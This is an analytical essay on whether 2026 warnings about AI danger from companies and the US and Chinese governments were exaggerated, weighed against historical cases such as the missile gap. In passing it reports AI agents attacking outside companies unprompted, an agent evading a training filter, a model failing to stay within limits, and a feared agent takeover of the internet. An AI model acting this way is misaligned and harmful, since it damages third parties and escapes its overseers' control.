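Karpf's main objection is to ask why the public should trust the industry to regulate itself. The objection does not depend on motive, and he is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine. He also agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse. Amodei had partly anticipated the objection by asking governments to require the evaluators, and his second essay asked Congress for binding rules. Until such rules exist, however, Anthropic decides which evaluators to admit and what to do about their findings.

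Another complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from AI's current harms, such as using writers' work without permission and consuming water and electricity. This could happen, since news coverage is limited, but in 2026 attention to the two kinds of harm seems to have grown together. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun describes how public anger about data centres merged with worry about uncontrolled agents from August onwards. Politicians and broadcasters who had distrusted the safety campaigners as part of Silicon Valley began to take up their cause. The essay's main example was a harm that had already happened.

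### Probabilities that nobody can test

Critics such as Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of AI systems, object that nobody can test these probabilities. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of millions of houses, but nobody has such records for civilisations that built superintelligence. Humanity's survival to 2036 would not refute Hubinger's estimate, because he gave survival a chance of up to 90 per cent.

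Surviving the decade would be only weak evidence against a high estimate of extinction risk. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10 per cent, another puts it at 0.1 per cent, and a listener initially thinks each is equally likely to be right. The chance of surviving those ten years is 90 per cent on the first view and 99.9 per cent on the second. If they pass safely, the listener should still give the first person a 47 per cent chance of having been right. A speaker can therefore give a figure of this kind with almost no risk that events will prove it wrong.

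Hubinger's figure may be sincere even though nobody can check it, and people often have to act on such judgements. But it shows what he believes and little about why. His statement that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence was more useful, because he was in a position to know, it embarrassed his employer, and embedded evaluators could check it.

Amodei's warning about the internet gives a date, between March and September 2027, but it would not be disproved if no takeover happened by then. He wrote only that a swarm "could be capable" of the takeover if it combined greater abilities with the same bad behaviour. If nothing happens, he can say that safeguards worked or that no swarm misbehaved. Evaluators could test the claim about ability by releasing agents on a large simulated network with many kinds of computer and active defenders.

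The evidence at the time fell well short of showing that AI could control the entire internet while owners tried to get their machines back. OpenAI's agents had shown that they would attack outsiders without instructions, and the UK's AI Security Institute had found in the spring that the best models could take over small, weakly defended networks. Amodei described the takeover as a worry, so he did not clearly exaggerate under the definition used here, but he gave no estimate of how an attack on one company would grow into control of millions of others' machines. Newspapers mostly repeated the dramatic outcome and the deadline, and paid less attention to the conditions.

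### Scott Alexander's defence

The blogger Scott Alexander answers the suspicions in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, an article on his site Astral Codex Ten. He considers three: that the companies are advertising their products, that they are distracting people from nearer harms, and that they want regulation to shut out competitors. He calls them all "clearly false" and gives three arguments.

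He first says that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. His main evidence is a survey, which he dates to 2024, in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72 per cent wanted research on AI safety to have higher priority.

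The survey is good evidence that the worry exists well beyond a few companies with shares to sell, but weaker evidence of how common it is. People who think AI might kill everyone may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it. If 35 per cent of the researchers invited held that view and were twice as likely to reply as the others, they would make up 52 per cent of those who replied. In a similar survey that Grace and others ran in 2023, only about 15 per cent of those invited replied. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the risk at 10 per cent or more, depending on how the question was worded.

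The question also combined extinction with outcomes that people would survive, so the answers are not directly comparable with Hubinger's figure. People who write good papers about machine learning are not necessarily good at forecasting its effects on humanity. The figures Alexander gives do not compare academics with company employees, so they cannot show that the two groups are equally concerned.

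Alexander also points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists known as the "godfathers" of AI, who have warned of catastrophe since 2023. Hinton became independent only that year, when he left Google. Alexander mentions that the third, Yann LeCun, is not worried and runs a $3 billion AI company. The company gives LeCun an interest in reassuring people, but someone who discounts his view for that reason can't easily object when others discount Amodei's.

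His second argument is that the leaders expressed the same fears before they had AI companies. In 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei took part in a long written debate about the danger from superintelligence. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped to make them cooperate. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. Amodei's earlier statements are strong evidence that he did not invent his fear to sell shares in 2026.

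This argument is weaker for Altman. Alexander quotes him saying in February 2015, ten months before he founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. But by May of that year, according to the journalist Andrew Marantz, Altman was proposing a Manhattan Project for AI to Musk. He may have believed the warning and also have been thinking about an organisation that would benefit from it. Early statements also can't show that someone believes a newer claim. Amodei's record supports his sincerity about superintelligence, but he did not say in 2013 that agents might take over the internet by 2027.

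Alexander's remaining argument is that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". They do conflict, because advertising works best if customers think the product is powerful and safe enough to buy, while regulatory capture requires politicians to think it too dangerous for most companies to make. The advertising would also hurt the company if it brought the kind of trouble that Anthropic had with the government in June.

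But people sometimes attempt foolish plans, and most critics' arguments do not depend on a plot. Anthropic could sincerely fear AI and still choose the remedies that suit it best and enjoy the publicity. Alexander refutes the claim that the companies made up the danger, but he has a weaker case against the claim that they use it to their advantage.

### What the companies gave up

Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of belief than essays. Coxon's case shows that the sacrifice can be hard to measure. Alexander writes that Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares. But by Coxon's own account, which Mint reports, he left after four months, and Anthropic's staff own none of their shares until they have worked there for six. He therefore gave up no shares he already owned, though he would have started to receive them two months later. He also had none whose value a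 frightening post might raise. Daniel Kokotajlo made a clearer sacrifice when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million.

The companies also held back some of their work. The table is based on OpenAI's account of its August pauses, Anthropic's statement of 31 August, reports by the Press Trust of India and Reuters on OpenAI in September, and Freedom Bunker's article on Anthropic in November.

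| Month in 2026 | Company | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of training meant to prepare its latest models for release; its largest planned training run until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability; some higher-risk training for several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models; the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
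| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks; general release of new frontier models |

In the statement of 31 August, nearly two weeks before the essay, Anthropic said it had halted the outside hacking tests and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Press claims that the company had paused nothing before it asked others to slow down were therefore wrong. It had not stopped training in general, though, so a critic who meant only that would have been right.

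OpenAI made the larger sacrifices in August and September, but it had less choice. Its agents had attacked another company in July, and on 20 September another agent got past a filter during training and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given. Any company whose product kept breaking its limits would have reason to stop, if only to avoid lawsuits. The pauses are strong evidence that OpenAI took the problem of uncontrolled agents seriously, but weak evidence about whether its leaders expect extinction.

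Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence of a voluntary sacrifice, because Amodei said that no incident had caused it. He called six weeks "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Outsiders cannot easily check how much time Anthropic gave up, since only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have been ready to begin. The blogger TheZvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not, and that circumstances sometimes force it to act.

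Other conduct fits the warnings less well. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after the essay. This broke no promise, since Amodei had said that pacing would not mean a halt, but it shows how little the essay changed at first. Musk thought Amodei was right, but his company had raised $20 billion to develop AI and its infrastructure faster. Google, whose AI chief had also backed the essay, released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

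Anthropic now waits 14 days before using each new model that advances the frontier in research on its successors, except for work on safety. Amodei wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days, so the company has accepted less than a quarter of the delay he wants in law. That is what one would expect from someone who believes the danger is real but fears losing to competitors who do not wait, but also from someone who wants credit for caution while giving up little.

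## How Washington and Beijing have used claims about AI danger

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei published his essay, both governments responded with hostility. President Trump said of the idea that AI might take over the world, "The whole thing is a hoax." A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering". Either government could easily have used the essay and the fear of uncontrolled AI to press its rival to slow down, but neither did. The alarming claims American officials made in 2026 were mostly about China. Chinese officials' claims were more varied, and some were close to Amodei's.

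### Two messages from Beijing on one day

The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. An editorial in the state-owned newspaper China Daily described the slowdown calls by Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. The newspaper argued that restrictions on chips had failed to stop Chinese companies from building competitive models, so the Americans were now trying to restrict software.

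Also on 14 September, TC260, an official committee that sets Chinese cybersecurity standards, published the third edition of its guidance on AI risks. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) said in its preface that AI already showed signs of accelerating its own progress, as models learned to optimise and recursively improve themselves, and that people should watch carefully whether the technology might advance beyond what humans can foresee and control. Recursive self-improvement was one of Amodei's two main reasons for slowing down.

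The two messages conflict less than they appear to. According to Global Times, another state-backed newspaper, Guo was answering a question about Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage in AI would threaten American security. Mint reports that the question also covered the calls to slow down. Guo could reject the description of his country as a threat and still accept that AI might escape human control. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that the next day he called for governments to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". Chinese officials objected much more to Amodei's remedy and motives than to his account of the technology.

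Chinese state media had a fair point that the measures Amodei asked for, tighter chip controls and a crackdown on copying, would hurt Chinese companies whatever his reasons. Their evidence about his motive was weaker. Global Times pointed out that Anthropic's plans to sell shares had become public the day before the essay, and that the company had signed enormous contracts for computing power, including more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon. Anthropic clearly expects to grow, but it could need that computing power to serve customers even if it improved its models more slowly. Altman and Musk endorsed the essay within hours, but they might have done so simply because they agreed with it.

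The analyst Ma Jihua told Global Times that "No company will actually slow down." Anthropic had already paused some training in August, and it says it delayed its next model in November. Unless Anthropic's account is false, his prediction was too sweeping. Global Times was also making a case for Chinese AI, since it ended its investigation of the American companies by praising China's open models.

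The framework also includes a Chinese complaint about American policy. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean analysis in OhmyNews, reports that one clause lists supply disruptions caused by some countries' export controls as an inherent safety risk of AI. An appendix reportedly defines trustworthy AI partly by respect for national sovereignty and the right not to have to take sides. A chip shortage may well harm Chinese developers, but it is odd to list it beside models that evade human control. This clause comes closer than any other Chinese statement in 2026 to using the language of AI safety to put pressure on Washington.

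Most of the document serves a more ordinary purpose, which is to guide people who develop, install and use AI. The committee launched it at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's official notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The committee also included an English version, presumably for foreign governments and companies. The drafters still called promoting innovation the first priority.

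Rules that burden Chinese companies are better evidence of what officials believe. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* describes a May 2026 policy in which three Chinese government bodies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and required developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents. China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. These measures are much milder than a slowdown, but they started months before Amodei's essay, so officials cannot have invented the concern to answer him.

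### Why Chinese officials rank the risks differently

Brookings researcher Kyle Chan thinks Americans too often assume Chinese officials share their fears. In *China is scared of AI, but not in the way US* (2026), he writes that AI as a threat to humanity's existence is not central to Chinese policy, and that the founders of Chinese AI companies do not talk about it as Altman has. Officials worry more about fake videos of political leaders, chatbots that say the wrong thing about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, children's safety, and unrest that could threaten the Communist Party. Most new AI models for the public must pass government tests before release, and the tests generally cover these kinds of risks.

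He attributes the difference mainly to expectations about the technology. Chinese companies are also working on recursive self-improvement, but they have less computing power and are progressing more slowly. They therefore believe that AI is still a long way from improving itself beyond human control, and officials seem to agree. If they sincerely believe this, they have little reason to accept a slowdown, and an American who asks for one will seem to be protecting a lead.

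Chan's explanation creates a problem for Amodei's plan. If the danger looks distant to Beijing because China is short of chips, tighter chip controls would make it look even more distant and weaken the Chinese government's interest in a shared speed limit. China might still negotiate to have the controls lifted, but that bargain would be more about trade than safety.

Chan also sees limited signs that Chinese officials have begun to take large-scale dangers more seriously. Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of "loss of control" in July. Outlook India reports that on 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the cyberspace regulator, urged particular vigilance against frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. Chinese state media had widely covered the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

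The other concern was hacking. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. Speakers usually have poor evidence about a rival's capabilities, but American companies had advertised this one themselves, and a British institute had tested some of it. The tests had not shown that Mythos could disable a power grid, and Chen did not claim that it could. His warning did not go beyond the evidence, even though a security minister stands to gain from fear of foreign hackers.

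Anthropic meant its April announcement for software companies, banks and customers, but Chinese security officials took it as news about what the United States could do to China.

### A "hoax" and a dangerous rival

Trump made his remark about a hoax while speaking to Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, and told him that the United States had to beat China. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump said, according to Mint. He offered no evidence for this prediction, which was at least as confident as anything Amodei had written. A hoax is a deliberate deception, so Trump was also making a claim about motive, and Amodei's statements from 2013 are strong evidence against that claim.

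He added that critics of AI were playing into the hands of people who did not want it to succeed, and that this "could also be China". That same day, Chinese officials and newspapers were attacking the proposal he had in mind. A slower American industry might have benefited China, but the Chinese government evidently did not think Amodei's version would.

Trump's officials spoke of AI as dangerous mainly when they were talking about China. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the biggest AI risk for the United States was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that AI companies should answer for what they create, but that staying ahead of China was important. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, argued that the United States would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium.

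Bessent made his most exaggerated claim in a television interview on 20 November: "Any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models" (quoted in Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). "SI" stands for superintelligence, the administration's name for AI. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations. Even the hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state in 2025 had used Claude, an American model.

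Bessent almost certainly knew all this. In April he had helped call an emergency meeting of bankers about Mythos. In May he said the Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to repair weaknesses in their software, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. His claim in November went further than his own evidence supported, so it was an exaggeration and not just an error, though he may have been speaking loosely on live television.

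A narrower version of Bessent's argument would have been reasonable. Chinese companies publish many powerful models that anyone can download and alter, and Chan thinks these probably pose many of the same risks as American ones, including helping terrorists. But Bessent concluded that the best defence was for American laboratories to "continue at the frontier". He used the danger of AI to argue for building it faster, and his argument would have been less convincing if he had mentioned that American models had carried out attacks too.

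### Copying, and the word "superintelligence"

In September, three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American ones, which outsiders also find hard to check. The American developers have the best evidence, because they can see which accounts send their models suspiciously large numbers of questions, but they rarely publish those records. Chinese state media describe the copying as merely alleged.

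If the accusation of copying is true, it is a reason to protect American models better. It also makes the warning that China will overtake the United States less alarming, because a company that learns mainly by copying will struggle to pass the company it copies. The accusation and the warning could still both be right if Chinese developers caught up by copying and then found better methods of their own. American officials have not explained how much of China's progress they attribute to copying and how much to its own methods.

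Chinese claims are similarly hard to reconcile. China Daily argued that the chip restrictions had failed, yet a Chinese safety framework lists export controls as a risk. Global Times argued that Americans had good reason to be anxious about Chinese competition, citing a Stanford University report that put the overall performance gap between the leading American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. That figure does not show that the two countries are almost level, because a gap of a few per cent on a set of tests can still represent many months of work.

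The administration's choice of words adds to the confusion. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a kind of AI that does not exist yet, but Trump uses it for all AI. After he met Xi in Washington in September, the White House announced that both sides had agreed to use the term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Three days later, Guo still referred to talks on "artificial intelligence".

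Calling present-day AI "superintelligence" makes it sound more powerful than it is, but Trump probably did not choose the word to frighten anyone. He told an audience in Shenzhen that the technology was "almost completely good" and that people had to "cherish it". His usage causes a practical problem because the word now has two very different meanings in American politics. In November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a ban on artificial superintelligence, which would cover every chatbot in the country if the word meant what the administration uses it to mean.

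### Claims about Chinese military AI

The Chinese army does not publish its software, so outsiders cannot download and test it as they can Chinese chatbots. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research organisation in Washington. He says the army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster and gain an advantage by acting before its adversaries can.

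This is a plausible aim for any army, but Liao's remarks do not show whether Chinese commanders have such a system, whether it works or how much they trust it. He himself says there is a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI mistakes could start or escalate a war. Amodei's claim that China could dominate democracies with drones has the same weakness.

Better intelligence might not help as much as it did in 1961, when satellite photographs disproved the missile gap. Photographs may show how many drones there are, but not whether a person or a program chooses their targets. An official could therefore exaggerate Chinese military AI with little risk of being proved wrong. The same lack of evidence could also lead officials to underestimate it.

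China has similar grounds for suspicion. On 30 September the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. Chan writes that Chinese officials are very worried about American AI weapons, and that Americans are just as worried about Chinese ones. The public announcement of a new command is better evidence of intent than most of what outsiders know about the Chinese programme, but it too provides little evidence of what the weapons can do.

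### The dialogue and the Shenzhen understanding

Despite these suspicions, the two governments had been arranging talks on AI since the spring. In May the Chinese government confirmed that they would hold a formal dialogue, and the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) names misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs as a worry both sides shared.

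Each side took the talks as a sign of its own strength. In May Bessent said he did not think there would be any discussions if China were leading, and that the United States would set "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and spread them worldwide. In July Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). When each government treats the other's interest in safety as a sign of weakness, officials on both sides have good reason not to sound frightened.

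The agreements that followed were cautious:

| Date in 2026 | Subject | Who announced it | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 September | A regular dialogue, and a channel for reporting incidents | The White House, in a fact sheet | Which incidents count, and what each side has to report |
| 10 November | Sharing methods for testing models before release | Bessent, who said he expected it | When it would start, and which models it would cover |
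| 20 November | Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent, in a television interview | Which actions count, and how either side could check |

Bessent suggested in September that the dialogue might also cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Both countries face these dangers, and neither government would have to blame the other for them.

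His speech of 10 November was more restrained than his television interviews. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he told an organisation promoting relations with China that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also told his listeners to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. Ten days later he told a business channel that every AI attack came from Chinese models.

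Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the account Bessent gave the next day, in which he described two rules as if they were one. He first said that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which could cover anything from ordering spare parts to shooting down a drone. He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", a much narrower limit that would leave armies free to automate a great deal.

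Even the narrower rule depends on what counts as involvement. An officer who spends an hour checking a proposed strike is involved, but so is one who approves 500 targets with a single click. Liao worries that commanders under pressure will come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless their governments clearly define which decisions people must make.

The Chinese account was vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This is compatible with Bessent's version but does not mention military decisions. VOA found that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. Trump told reporters that he and Xi agreed on some "joint guardrails", which may refer to the same thing.

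In the understanding Bessent described, neither leader gave anything up, neither could easily catch the other breaking it, and each can interpret it as he likes because there is no agreed text. It could still be useful, because both governments presumably want to avoid an accidental war, but it is not evidence that either army has changed its plans.

In the same week, the Trump administration moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced AI chips remotely, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by 28 November neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. The two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

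### Whether both governments play down the shared danger

Little in the public record suggests that either government has exaggerated the danger of uncontrolled AI to frighten the other. Each may instead play down that shared danger while emphasizing the threat from the other. A government might do this to protect an industry it depends on for growth, to avoid looking weak, or to justify spending on its own AI.

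Trump's statements in September fit this explanation well. He dismissed the fear of a takeover ten days before he hosted Xi, while Bessent, his Treasury secretary, was preparing an incident channel with Chinese officials. If the danger were a hoax, officials would have little need to discuss agents that nobody can control. But this may show only that Trump and Bessent disagreed, or that Trump cared more about cyberattacks than about takeovers.

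By November Trump's tone had changed. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. The attack on Hugging Face alone cannot explain the change, because it happened well before he called the danger a hoax. He may have become more worried, or he may have wanted something to show for his meeting with Xi.

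The explanation fits China less well. Chinese regulators were writing about loss of control in May, Xi mentioned it in July, and the September framework, a document for Chinese companies, discusses it at length. A government trying to hide the danger from its own industry would be unlikely to do this. State newspapers did concentrate on American motives, though, and Chen warned about American models. Brian Tse, who runs the consultancy Concordia AI, told Outlook India that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ over how to describe and rank them.

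Officials who play down a danger must also believe it is worse than they admit. Chan's account suggests that many Chinese officials really think the most extreme dangers are remote, and they could be wrong without misleading anyone. On the American side, Bessent's claim about Chinese models is the clearest case of an official leaving out what he knew, and it concerned attacks that had already happened.

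The incident channel could provide better evidence than these speeches of whether each government takes the shared danger seriously. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese company during a test, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, reporting it promptly would embarrass an American developer and support the Chinese complaint that American models are a threat. A US government report despite those drawbacks would be credible evidence that it took the danger seriously, as would a Chinese report about a Chinese model.

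## When exaggeration pays and what it costs

In these seven cases, speakers seem to have gained most when they exaggerated to an audience at home about a rival abroad, and much less when they tried to frighten the rival itself. The missile gap has two rows in the table because Khrushchev made a different kind of claim from the American politicians and generals.

| Case and speaker | Kind of claim | Audience | Gain sought | Could anyone check at the time? | What later evidence showed | Effect on the audience |
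|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gap: Khrushchev | Own strength | Western governments | Concessions over Berlin | Hardly, until the satellite photographs | Four launchers in mid-1961 | Many believed him, but NATO did not yield |
| Missile gap: US Air Force, Kennedy | Rival's strength | Congress, voters | Weapons, votes | Hardly, until the same photographs | Forecasts far too high | Probably helped to keep spending high |
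| Missile defence: the Pentagon | Own strength | Moscow, and in effect Congress | Leverage in arms talks | No, the plan was secret | No faked hit; the 1984 hit was real | Little sign of a change in Soviet policy; later distrust in Congress |
| Atomic scientists, nuclear winter | Shared danger | Public, both superpowers | Arms control | The models, but not the outcome | Less cooling than first claimed, but still a serious risk | Hearings, but no proven effect on superpower treaties |
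| China and AGI: Altman, other executives, officials | Rival's plans | Officials, Congress | Money, chip rules, lighter regulation | Intelligence agencies could look | No sign of a crash programme, though some Chinese firms want AGI | The story spread widely in Washington |
| Model warnings: OpenAI, Anthropic | Danger of own product | Public, customers, governments | Time to prepare, perhaps publicity | GPT-2 only partly; Mythos within weeks | No strong evidence of GPT-2 misuse; Mythos very good at exploiting flaws | Publicity, an emergency bank meeting, later official hostility |
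| Slowdown call: Amodei and others | Shared danger, rival's progress | Governments, competitors, investors | Common limits, curbs on China | Current models, but not the forecasts | Too early to say | Competitors agreed; Trump and Beijing were hostile |
| Washington and Beijing | Rival's models and motives | Own public, each other | Advantage for own industry | Some claims, easily | American models had carried out attacks too | Suspicion, but also a cautious dialogue |

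The table includes only cases in which somebody suspected exaggeration. It leaves out any general or executive who exaggerated without anyone noticing, so it probably makes exaggeration look less effective than it is.

### Five conditions that favour exaggeration

Suppose a company would gain $100 million if people believed an inflated claim, but lose $200 million if the exaggeration were exposed. If the company thinks there is an even chance that people will believe the claim, making it is worth $50 million on average before any penalty. A purely selfish company would therefore make the claim if the chance of exposure were below one in four. Companies have more reason to exaggerate when belief is more likely, exposure is less likely or the penalty is smaller.

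An exaggeration is less likely to be exposed when it concerns private information. Khrushchev and the Pentagon both knew things about their weapons that outsiders could not see. Altman's reported claim about a Chinese AGI programme did less well with intelligence officials, who could investigate it. But people can exaggerate even when the facts are public. In November, Bessent said that every AI attack came from Chinese models, although anyone could have read about attacks that used American ones.

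Slow checks also help people who exaggerate, because they may have moved on before the answer arrives. The dispute over the missile gap took almost four years after Sputnik to settle, and the missile defence deception stayed secret for about ten. Claims about AGI may take even longer to check. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses "deep hype" for promises to transform civilisation at some vague future date, which can hold investors' attention because nobody can test them yet. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* similarly notes that, almost by definition, nobody can predict exactly what the "wonder-weapons" that AGI might produce would look like. Honest forecasts can't be tested yet either, so being untestable is not a sign of bad faith.

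Exaggeration works only if the exaggerator benefits before the claim is checked. Kennedy won the presidency in November 1960, and the intelligence agencies did not drop the idea of a missile gap until the following September. Khrushchev needed concessions before his bluff was exposed, and he didn't get them. Exaggeration suits elections, contracts and share sales because people rarely reverse them when they learn more.

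The penalties for being wrong were mostly light and rather unfair. Kennedy became president, the Air Force got its missiles, and Bessent has faced no obvious consequences. Sagan's reputation suffered more, even though he had published enough for other scientists to find his mistakes. If audiences punish only the errors they can identify, speakers do better by being vague.

Speakers have an easier time when their audience is already inclined to believe them. After Sputnik, senators were more suspicious of low estimates than of high ones. Both the Pentagon and Soviet officials treated nuclear winter as support for policies they already had. But a speaker can be believed and still not get what he wants, as Khrushchev found over Berlin.

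### Where AI differs from missiles

American satellites could photograph Soviet missile bases without Soviet permission, but there is no equivalent for AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that no one can count AI as easily as planes or missiles, and that assessments of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. They fear that two governments could each conclude that it was the stronger and go to war. Developers hold the best evidence, so an outsider who wants to check a company's claim usually needs that company's permission.

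Once outsiders have access, however, they can check a model much faster than analysts could count missiles. The UK's AI Security Institute published its first results on Mythos the same month Anthropic announced the model. But testers can't examine a model that doesn't exist yet, so a developer who wanted to exaggerate without being caught would talk about future models, as would an honest developer who was worried about them.

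A company's statement about AI reaches investors, regulators and foreign armies at the same time. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, as evidence of American state power, even though a private company had built it. An executive who boasts to investors about a coming breakthrough may alarm foreign militaries without meaning to.

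### Why states and firms hide their strength

Some capabilities stop working once a rival knows about them. Green and Long (2017) report in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* that the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s and kept quiet about it. A spy ring eventually told the Soviet Union, which took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover part of its tracking ability. But a secret capability cannot deter anyone, and a rival may dismiss a claim made without evidence as a trick.

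Green and Long suggest that governments deciding whether to reveal a capability ask whether they could replace it and how easily the rival could counter it. They think hiding an alleged American programme of the early 1980s for disrupting Soviet military communications was an obvious choice, because the programme was unusual and the Soviets could have repaired the weaknesses fairly easily. By contrast, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence radio. The ability was not unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul. In a later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) find that states in a long peacetime rivalry are more likely to reveal a capability when others could duplicate it and the rival may struggle to respond.

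Software flaws resemble the submarine secret, because an owner who learns of a flaw can repair it. Anthropic wanted the flaws repaired, so it had a reason to tell software companies what Mythos had found. An intelligence agency with the same model would have had a reason to say nothing if it wanted to use the flaws in attacks. People who judge governments' AI by what governments announce could therefore underestimate it.

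Governments can also show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, feeding the Soviets false technical details while letting them learn that the technology was real. Appearances can mislead without any false statement. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls that Soviet warships looked stronger than they were because their designers crowded the decks with visible missiles and antennae, while the Americans put better missiles out of sight inside the hull.

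Some strategists recommend this kind of selective disclosure. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* includes the Homing Overlay tests among its case studies, and according to an article in War on the Rocks, revealing capabilities can lead a rival to waste resources. But the Soviet response to the Strategic Defense Initiative added little to the burden on the Soviet economy, which is some reason for caution.

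Companies have another reason to stay silent, which is that if one announces it has solved a hard problem, its competitors learn that the problem can be solved. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) models firms that choose whether to disclose such a success, and cites other work in which firms disclose to show commitment or scare competitors out of the race.

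Secrecy may even prevent a race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the example of South Africa, which had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without prompting its rivals to build their own. The example is not very strong, because most of South Africa's neighbours could hardly have built a bomb anyway.

But secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to develop a technology while safety research advances at a fixed speed. When the technology gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its competitor responds, so it gains more by breaking an understanding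 to go slowly.

### Why understating danger also pays

Understating the dangers can benefit a company for the same reasons as exaggerating them. A company that calls its model safe can sell it sooner and may avoid regulation, and if something goes wrong years later, others will probably share the blame. Customers and investors would also rather hear good news. Jacob Coxon accused AI executives of understating the dangers when he said they admitted their fears only in private. Other companies will have noticed that Anthropic's warnings probably contributed to its trouble with the Trump administration in June.

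Understatement is harder to study than exaggeration because a company that stays silent about a danger leaves critics no statement to quote. People may therefore overestimate how common exaggeration is relative to understatement.

### When the rival races

Khrushchev apparently hoped that the United States would give way if it thought it was far behind in missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that his bluff "backfired" because the United States rapidly built more of them. This is only partly right, since most of the build-up came after Washington had learned that it was not behind.

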